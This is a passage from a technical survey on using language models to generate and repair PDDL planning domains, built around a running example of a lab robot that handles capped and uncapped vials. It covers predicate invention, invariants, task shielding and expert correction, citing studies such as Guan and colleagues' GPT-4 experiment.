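Records of people at work contain evidence of rules that trials on the gripper cannot reveal. If technicians always cap a vial before picking it up, the cautious learner SAM keeps the cap requirement. If SAM learns from random actions on the real gripper instead, one successful pick of an uncapped vial removes that requirement. This is consistent with SAM's safety guarantee, which covers whether plans will work, not whether the laboratory permits them.

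A learner that relies on demonstrations cannot distinguish a rule from a coincidence. Juba and colleagues' algorithm also infers from the technicians' record that `drop` requires a cap, which is fault E. *Inverse constraint learning* also uses the shortcuts that people decline to take, much as Sharma and colleagues do when they compare plan costs. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats actions as probably forbidden if they are part of the most rewarding behavior but experts do not take them. Skipping the caps would save the technicians two steps, so the fact that they never do it suggests a rule. They also never put down an uncapped vial, but they never held one, so their behavior is not evidence of a rule against it.

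Even so, technicians who cap vials out of habit would leave the same record as technicians who follow a rule. Experts also avoid more than the rule forbids. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the method recovers both the true failures and the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Suppose the rule is never to spill a sample, and technicians slow down well before the bench because they could not otherwise stop in time. The learner would forbid approaching the bench at speed, even for a robot with better brakes.

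### Facts that no predicate records

A domain has too few predicates if it gives the same state to two situations that the requester wants to treat differently. Under fault F, for example, a fresh vial and a spoiled one have the same state. A loop that compares predicted states with observed ones cannot detect the difference, because it describes both states using only the domain's predicates. The sample is ruined even though each action changes exactly the facts it should.

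Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, say that models of complex settings are inevitably incomplete. In a typical case from the 2021 paper on environment shaping, a designer includes the features that matter for moving a box but leaves out the rug, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it.

Some planners try to avoid such *side effects*, but they need a vocabulary too. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, study plans that change as little as possible beyond the goal. In their basic definition, a fact is a side effect if it is true after the plan but was neither true at the start nor part of the goal. Making an initially true fact false is also a side effect. By this definition, the nine-step plan has six:

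- Both vials have caps.
- Neither vial is in room A (two side effects).
- The robot is in room B and no longer in room A (two more).

All six are harmless, and the definition cannot include a spoiled sample because the domain has no fact for it. Minimizing side effects would not restore the rule about caps either, because in the domain with fault D, a plan that leaves the caps off has two fewer side effects.

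A generated domain could also include predicates that a person would not have thought of. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out that learned models may describe states in great detail, which would let a planner recognize changes that its users overlooked. A language model that reads about cold storage might well add a predicate for warm vials without being asked. The model can therefore avoid Fault F when it writes the first draft, but if the draft lacks the predicate, comparing states will not add it.

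### Failures that prompt a new predicate

A missing fact becomes visible if it changes whether an action works. Suppose condensation makes warm vials slippery, so the gripper drops them. The robot picks up `v1` but drops `v3`, although the two have the same cap and are in the same room. No deterministic domain with the existing predicates can explain both results.

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, use such contradictions to decide when a robot needs a new predicate. Their system starts with no predicates or action definitions at all and invents one in either of two cases:

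1. The current model predicts success for two executions of the same skill, but one succeeds and the other fails.
2. One execution succeeds and another fails, but both cause the same change in the state as the current predicates describe it.

A *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, then proposes a predicate that distinguishes the contrasting pair. The same kind of model judges from camera images whether the predicate holds. The system keeps a proposed predicate only if it helps explain the whole record, not just the pair. To find more contradictions, the system also chooses sequences that it predicts will contain a set mix of successes and failures, such as half of each.

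The two conditions also limit which predicates can be added. If the gripper handles warm and cold vials equally well, warmth never distinguishes a success from a failure, so it never prompts a predicate. Related systems depend on failure in a similar way. *VisualPredicator* (2024) can score a set of predicates by how well the set separates states where a skill failed from states where it succeeded. *ExoPredicator* (2025) has a prompt for requesting new predicates from a model after failed attempts.

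A person's complaint can stand in for a failure that the environment does not produce. In *InterPreT* (2024), a user explains in ordinary language why an action is infeasible or a goal unsatisfied, and a language model turns the explanation into predicates. One example in its prompt introduces `obj_close_enough`, which holds when the robot is less than a meter from the object. The same approach could add the predicate that fault F lacks, but only if someone first noticed the spoiled sample and a technician explained that it was useless because it had become warm.

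A thermometer would make warmth observable, but that would not be enough, because the record would still show the robot successfully delivering both warm and cold vials. Whether a warm sample is acceptable depends on its purpose, and that information can come only from the requester or a document.

Contradictory results can also come from chance. Yang and colleagues assume that the same action in the same physical state always has the same outcome, though they tolerate some errors in the observations. Suppose three of six picks fail at random. An unrelated predicate that is true of three of the six vials has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the failures exactly. If a model proposes 20 such predicates independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one matches. Only further picks would show that the match is a coincidence.

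### Time, chance and actions that overlap

Some facts are missing because the notation cannot express them. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines classical planning as planning for a world that is fully observable, deterministic and static (only the planner's own actions change it). Real laboratories can violate these assumptions.

| What the domain leaves out | Example | Result of ordinary tests | Test that would reveal it |
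|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Samples spoil after 10 minutes outside cold storage, and each action takes 2 | All nine steps run, but the second vial arrives after 18 minutes | Check the samples on arrival |
| Chance | Each action fails 5 percent of the time | The nine-step plan finishes in 63 percent of runs | Repeat the same plan and count failures |
| Concurrent actions | Two robots can each use the doorway, but not at the same time | Every sequence of single actions runs | Start two actions together |
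| Other agents | A technician sometimes moves a vial | The plan works while the technician is away | Run the plan during working hours |

Tests that execute one action at a time and record only whether it ran cannot detect duration or concurrency. In practice they also miss chance and the actions of other agents, although repeated runs would eventually produce different results. A repair loop that assumes a deterministic world then has to treat the difference as an error in a precondition, an effect or the initial state, and any edit it makes will conflict with some other run.

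Extensions of PDDL can express durations, and related languages can express probabilities and several agents. A repair loop that uses these richer languages still needs tests that measure those properties. For example, if a domain gives `move` a duration of one minute instead of two, tests that don't check timing will not detect the error.

### Tests in one place, use in another

A repair loop can only make a domain agree with the environment it runs in. Suppose the simulated laboratory has a door that is always open, while the real door is locked at night. The generated `move` action has no precondition about the door, and it passes every simulated test.

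A small calculation shows how little more simulation would help. Let $q$ be the share of real jobs that involve situations the simulator never produces, and suppose the other jobs resemble the simulated ones. After $n$ successful trials, the 95 percent bound on the failure rate in use is roughly

$$q + (1-q)\,\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tenth of the jobs take place at night, 300 successful trials give a bound of about 11 percent instead of 1 percent, and a million trials would lower it only to 10 percent.

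Experimenters sometimes introduce such a difference deliberately. To make symbolic planning easier, Zhu and colleagues turned off enemy movement in RTFM, a game in which the player has to defeat enemies. PSALM-V then won every game, but this result does not show how its domain would perform against moving enemies.

This fault can be detected in principle, because testing the domain where it will be used would expose the locked door. But such tests cost more and become outdated when somebody changes the lock or replaces the gripper.

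### Names that mislead

A domain can also predict every action correctly and still mislead people who write goals for it. Suppose the language model calls the cap predicate `(safe ?v)` instead of `(capped ?v)` and uses that name consistently. Someone who wants a usable sample delivered to room B adds `(safe v3)` to the goal. The robot caps v3, the spoiled vial, and carries it to room B, and the validator confirms that the goal holds.

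Planners, plan validators and exploration walks cannot, even in principle, detect an inaccurate predicate name. If someone replaces a predicate's name everywhere in the domain and problem files, the same action sequences remain executable and reach the same goals, so no test based only on those sequences can identify the accurate name. Comparing states can reveal the fault if something other than the domain gives the name its meaning. In SkillWrapper, for example, a foundation model judges each predicate from its label and an image. If asked whether a vial is safe, the model might disagree with the domain, which would reveal the fault, or it might see a cap and agree, which would leave the fault undetected.

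The evidence about people is an argument in a 2022 position paper by Klassen and colleagues. They warn that learned models may lead people to write incomplete goals more often, because people fail to consider all the ways a plan can change the environment. Their warning is about learned models in general, but misleading names are one plausible cause of the problem.

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, prompted to translate tasks into PDDL for a planner, solved 87 percent of BlocksWorld tasks but 37 percent of tasks in Mystery BlocksWorld, the renamed version. Their trained model fell less, from 98 to 71 percent. Models clearly rely on familiar names, so a model that writes goals may be misled by `safe` as easily as a person. The experiment tested whether unfamiliar names make a task harder, not whether a misleading name can make a wrong goal look right.

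A careful reader could avoid the mistake by checking the action definitions, where only `cap` makes a vial `safe`. This takes a minute in a domain with four actions, but it requires someone who can read PDDL, and automated repair is meant for requesters without such a person.

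## Expert correction and checks against written requirements

The vial robot's tests cannot show that the robot may pick up only capped vials, or that a sample is useless once it has grown warm. A person can supply the few missing facts by correcting a draft line by line, or can write a short list of requirements that every correct domain must meet and have a program check the draft against them.

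### Correcting a draft action by action

In the 2023 experiment by Guan and colleagues, people supplied nearly all the feedback about meaning. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time. Its prompt contained one or two worked examples from Blocksworld, a description of the setting and the robot's physical limits, a description of the action, and an initially empty list of the predicates so far. GPT-4 also had to explain each new predicate in English.

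After GPT-4 had written the last action, the whole process ran again with the full list of predicates, because a predicate from one action can reveal a condition missing from another. GPT-4 might overlook that some furniture has to be opened, for instance, until it has written the action that opens it.

VAL then checked for syntax errors, and the graduate students marked all other errors. Corrections were ordinary sentences, such as a note that an item should no longer be `pickupable` after the robot has mashed it.

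| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions | Errors, GPT-4 | Errors, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 | Over 218 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | Over 94 |

GPT-4 made about 2.4 errors per action in the household domain and 0.3 in Logistics and Tyreworld. The last two are competition domains that it had probably seen in training, but the experimenters created the household domain themselves, so the higher rate is a better guide to unfamiliar domains. Models have improved since 2023, but *ALPSBench*, a 2026 benchmark of 24 novel domains, still reports a significant gap after testing nine recent models.

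GPT-4 needed 59 messages to correct its 56 factual errors. It introduced a new error twice, and once the user had to repeat a correction. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not correct all of the same errors and sometimes added others.

With the corrected domains, the planner Fast Downward found plans for 95 percent of the 27 household tasks and for all 21 Logistics tasks. The only failures came from goals that GPT-4 had translated wrongly. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, it succeeded on 15 percent of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks. These rates rose to 48 and 33 percent after GPT-4 received up to eight rounds of feedback from VAL, which checked its plans against the corrected domains.

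The corrected domains were useful, but the experiment could not show how many faults the students missed, because their annotations defined what counted as an error. The planner would still have run if they had overlooked a missing precondition. Fast Downward also returned some plans that were possible but strange, such as putting a knife on a toaster for no reason. Some instructions required steps in an order that the domain's predicates could not express. GPT-4's plans followed that order, even when they were wrong in other ways.

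Guan and colleagues intended their method for users who cannot read PDDL, since a language model can translate each action into English. In their experiment, however, PDDL experts found the errors. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can follow corrections written in English, but not that the intended users would know which corrections to write.

### Which of those errors a loop would now catch

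Later sources of feedback could replace part of the students' work. The next table shows how they apply to the errors that Guan and colleagues describe.

| GPT-4's error | Feedback that would expose it | Feedback that would usually miss it |
|---|---|---|
| An argument of `object-on` has the wrong type | A type check | None that reads the file |
| The robot can pick up an object with others stacked on it | A simulator that enforces stacking, or a review of a plan that does this | A planner, reference plans |
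| Mashed food is still `pickupable` | A comparison of states before and after mashing | A planner, reference plans |
| The same fact is both added and deleted | A static check, though it cannot tell which effect is right | A planner, if the fact should be true |
| A precondition repeats what another one implies | A reader | Every test of behavior |

The last error is harmless, so it matters little if a feedback loop misses it. The second and third errors make the domain too permissive, and catching them reliably requires an environment that models stacking and mashing. For a new household robot, someone may have to build that simulator, which requires much of the same knowledge that the students needed to correct the domain.

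### Requirements that hold in every state

An *invariant* is a condition that holds in every state the robot can reach. The laboratory's rule gives the invariant that no uncapped vial is ever held. It takes one line and doesn't mention `pick` or any other action, so its author doesn't need to know how the domain divides the robot's work into actions.

A program can often prove an invariant $\varphi$ without listing the reachable states. It checks that $\varphi$ holds at the start and that no action can break it:

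$$\varphi(s) \text{ and } pre(a) \subseteq s \;\Longrightarrow\; \varphi\big((s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)\big).$$

In the intended domain, `cap` only adds caps, `move` changes neither caps nor what the robot holds, and `drop` only releases a vial. The only other action, `pick`, makes a vial held but requires it to have a cap. The invariant therefore holds for any number of vials and rooms, as long as the robot does not start out holding an uncapped vial. Under fault D, where `pick` does not require a cap, the proof fails at `pick`, which also identifies the action the repair loop should examine.

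A proof can fail even when the domain is correct. For example, the intended domain satisfies the requirement that the robot never holds two vials, but the proof covers every state in which that requirement holds, including an impossible one where the robot holds `v1` and its hand is free. From that state, `pick` would give the robot a second vial, so the proof fails. Adding the condition that the hand is free only when the robot holds nothing rules out that state, and the two conditions together pass. Under fault C, they fail because `pick` does not require a free hand, so the robot can pick up a second vial while holding the first.

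*Event-B Agent* (2026) uses a language model to propose such supporting conditions. It builds models in Event-B, a formal notation that describes a system in increasing detail, and the language model suggests invariants that connect one level of detail to the next. Because the suggestions may be wrong, a model checker searches for counterexamples and contradictions before Event-B Agent attempts the proofs.

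*A Requirements Engineering-Driven Methodology for Planning Domain Generation via LLMs* (Casciani, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts from scenarios and user stories, which are short accounts of what someone wants to do. The pipeline writes a domain, checks the syntax and executes plans. It then extracts invariants automatically, and a language model uses them to refine the domain.

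Extracted invariants describe the draft, so they help only if a reader notices where they differ from the intended domain. Over-restrictive faults should be fairly easy to see. If somebody repairs fault A by declaring `gripper-empty` but never making it true, "no vial is ever held" becomes an invariant, which is clearly wrong for this robot. Under fault B, where `drop` never frees the hand, it is an invariant that the two vials are never both in room B, which contradicts the goal. An over-permissive fault shows up only as a missing invariant. Under fault D, the list would not include the statement that every held vial has a cap, and only a reader who knows that rule would notice.

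Casciani and colleagues assume a humanoid robot and enforce physical limits such as how much its hands can carry. Fault C requires this kind of knowledge, which a language model usually has. In tests on synthetic room environments, their method produced domains that they consider semantically sound, based on the judgment of experts and of a language model. These judgments don't test the domains' behavior, and both the experts and the model could overlook the same missing line.

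### Forbidden outcomes and their repair

A planner can check the same rule on one problem at a time if it is given a violation of the rule as its goal. This covers fewer cases than the proof, but the counterexample is a plan that someone can read without knowing PDDL, such as the single `pick` action for fault D.

*Planning task shielding*, the method of Pozanco and colleagues, then edits the actions until no such plan remains. Their formalism has no negative conditions, so the vial domain first needs a predicate `(uncapped ?v)` that `cap` deletes. The forbidden goal is then to hold `v1` while `(uncapped v1)` is true. Seven single edits prevent this, all of them to the concrete action `(pick v1 room-a)`:

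| Edit | Number of such edits | Shortest plan for the two-vial problem |
|---|---|---|
| Require `(capped v1)` | 1 | 8 steps |
| Delete `(uncapped v1)` as an effect | 1 | 7 steps |
| Stop adding `(holding v1)` | 1 | No plan |
| Require a fact that is never true at that point, such as `(holding v1)` | 4 | No plan |

Requiring that the two-vial problem stay solvable eliminates five of the seven repairs. One of the remaining two is correct. The other lets the robot pick up the open vial but deletes the fact that the vial is uncapped, so the forbidden state no longer occurs in the model, though it still can in reality. Adding an invariant that every vial is either capped or uncapped would rule out this repair.

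Even the right edit protects only `v1`, and the eight-step plan carries `v2` without a cap. Pozanco and colleagues edit concrete actions and leave repairing whole schemas to future work, so for now a person or a language model would have to generalize the edit to every vial.

They tested several algorithms on 90 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each:

- The fastest picks one fact in the forbidden goal and removes every effect that can produce it. It succeeded on all 90 tasks.
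- Another samples up to 100 plans and calculates the fewest edits that block them. It succeeded on 49.
- An exhaustive search tries all single edits before any pair, so its repairs are always the smallest possible. It succeeded on 42.

A repair counts as successful if it makes the forbidden goal unreachable, regardless of what else it changes. On the vial problem, the fastest algorithm would remove `(holding v1)` from the effects of picking up `v1` in either room, so the robot could never lift that vial again. Pozanco and colleagues also found odd repairs in their results. One made a Blocksworld action require that a block be on top of itself. Another allowed a satellite to calibrate an instrument only if the instrument was already calibrated. Restricting the permitted edits would prevent some of these repairs, and checking a list of tasks that must remain possible would expose others.

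Shielding also cannot help when the forbidden state already holds at the start, as when a technician has put an uncapped vial in the gripper. In that case, the requirement "no uncapped vial is ever held" is stricter than the laboratory's rule, as an avoid condition would be, so even a short requirement can be wrong.

### Why fault F needs a new word first

Fault F blocks both checks. The requester can write "the robot never picks up a spoiled sample" as easily as the rule about caps, but the domain has no predicate for warm vials, so neither an invariant nor a forbidden goal can express this rule.

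Trying to translate the sentence is still useful. If a language model does the translation and writes `(too-warm ?v)`, a parser reports an undeclared predicate, which is the first sign that the domain's vocabulary is too small. But the model may instead use the closest existing predicate. If it translates "spoiled" as "uncapped", every check runs without revealing the fault. Instructing the model to list the requirements it cannot express would make this less likely.

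Once someone has declared the predicate and marked `v3` as too warm in the problem file, both checks work as they did for fault D. The planner reaches the forbidden state in two steps, by capping `v3` and picking it up, and the proof of the invariant fails at `pick`. Making `pick` require the absence of `(too-warm ?v)` fixes both failures. But the domain would still have no action that makes a vial too warm, so a sample that spoils on the way would satisfy the requirement. Covering that case would take a further requirement about time.

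### Questions that separate candidate domains

People can check a domain against a requirement only if someone thinks of that requirement. A program can help them think of requirements by generating questions about points on which several drafts of the domain disagree. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) warns that a single generated domain may omit constraints that people expect, and recommends generating several candidates and refining them toward what users need.

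The entropy formula for choosing experiments also works for choosing questions, with the user's answer as the outcome. Suppose again that nine of ten drafts require a free hand for `pick` and six require a cap. If each draft is equally likely to be right, asking "May the robot pick up a vial that has no cap?" yields 0.97 bits of information on average. Asking whether it can pick up a second vial while holding one yields 0.47 bits, so the question about caps should come first. Both questions are about the laboratory, so a technician can answer them without reading PDDL.

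For a single delivery, the program could skip both questions and use the nine-step plan, which works whatever the answers are. Asking them is worthwhile when many tasks will use the domain.

Answering a question about every undecided point can take an expert more effort than writing the domain. The record of one nine-step run leaves 25 possible preconditions and effects undecided, each needing its own yes-or-no question, while the whole domain has only 19 terms. Drafts from a language model shorten the list of questions because they mostly agree on the obvious points. But if every draft omits something, such as the cap requirement or a predicate for warm vials, no question is asked about it. An open question, such as "When should the robot leave a vial alone?", could uncover either omission, but the technician would have to recall the answer without a hint.

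### Whether people find the faults

Experts can miss errors too. A reviewer who has a 95 percent chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, has only about a 6 percent chance of finding all 56 in a draft like GPT-4's. In *Generating Domain Models for Automated Planning from Natural Language Descriptions*, Acitelli, Marella and colleagues had human experts and a language model judge domains for 30 tasks from Text2World, and concluded that the domains are correct in syntax and coherent in meaning. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how many faults the judges would have noticed, which could be measured simply by planting known errors among the domains.

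The closest user study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), concerns plans. It compared a PDDL solver with a language model that wrote plans directly, measuring how much participants trusted the plans, on a seven-point scale, and how accurately they evaluated them. The solver did best on both measures. Explanations from the language model made participants' evaluations more accurate but barely changed their trust. Letting the model refine its plan appeared to raise trust without changing accuracy.

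The study was preliminary, and its refined plans came from the same model. A repair loop with outside feedback is more trustworthy. Still, the result is a reason for caution about telling a reviewer that a domain has been through ten rounds of repair, because this might make the reviewer more confident without making the remaining faults easier to see.

Whether the reviewer checks actions or plans probably matters more. Guan and colleagues argue that correcting actions is no harder than correcting plans, because anyone who judges a plan must keep the actions in mind anyway. That seems right when the error is a subtle effect of an action several steps earlier. It is less convincing for missing preconditions such as faults C and D, which are easier to notice in a plan. But if the reviewer corrects the domain, nobody has to repeat the correction for the next plan.

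Written requirements take that advantage further. A correction applies to one draft, so if the model writes a new draft, the expert has to read that one too. The rule about caps applies to every draft, and a program can check 200 drafts against it overnight. Domain knowledge also has to be maintained, and Vallati, Barták and colleagues, in *Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling in the LLM Era*, count this, along with formulating and validating the knowledge, as the cornerstone of their field. If the laboratory buys a robot with two grippers, someone has to rewrite the actions and drop the requirement that the robot never holds two vials, but the rule about caps stays the same.

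The reply is weaker on completeness. A person who forgets a rule while reading a draft may also forget it while writing requirements. The list of requirements also may not stay short in a large domain. Guan and colleagues' household robot domain had 22 actions and 53 errors, and one requirement might have covered several of those errors or only one. But people who write requirements have help that a reader of PDDL lacks. Several people can contribute what they know from their own jobs. For example, the technician who throws away spoiled samples may be the only person who would think to mention them, despite never having seen the domain. Many of the rules are also already written in safety manuals.
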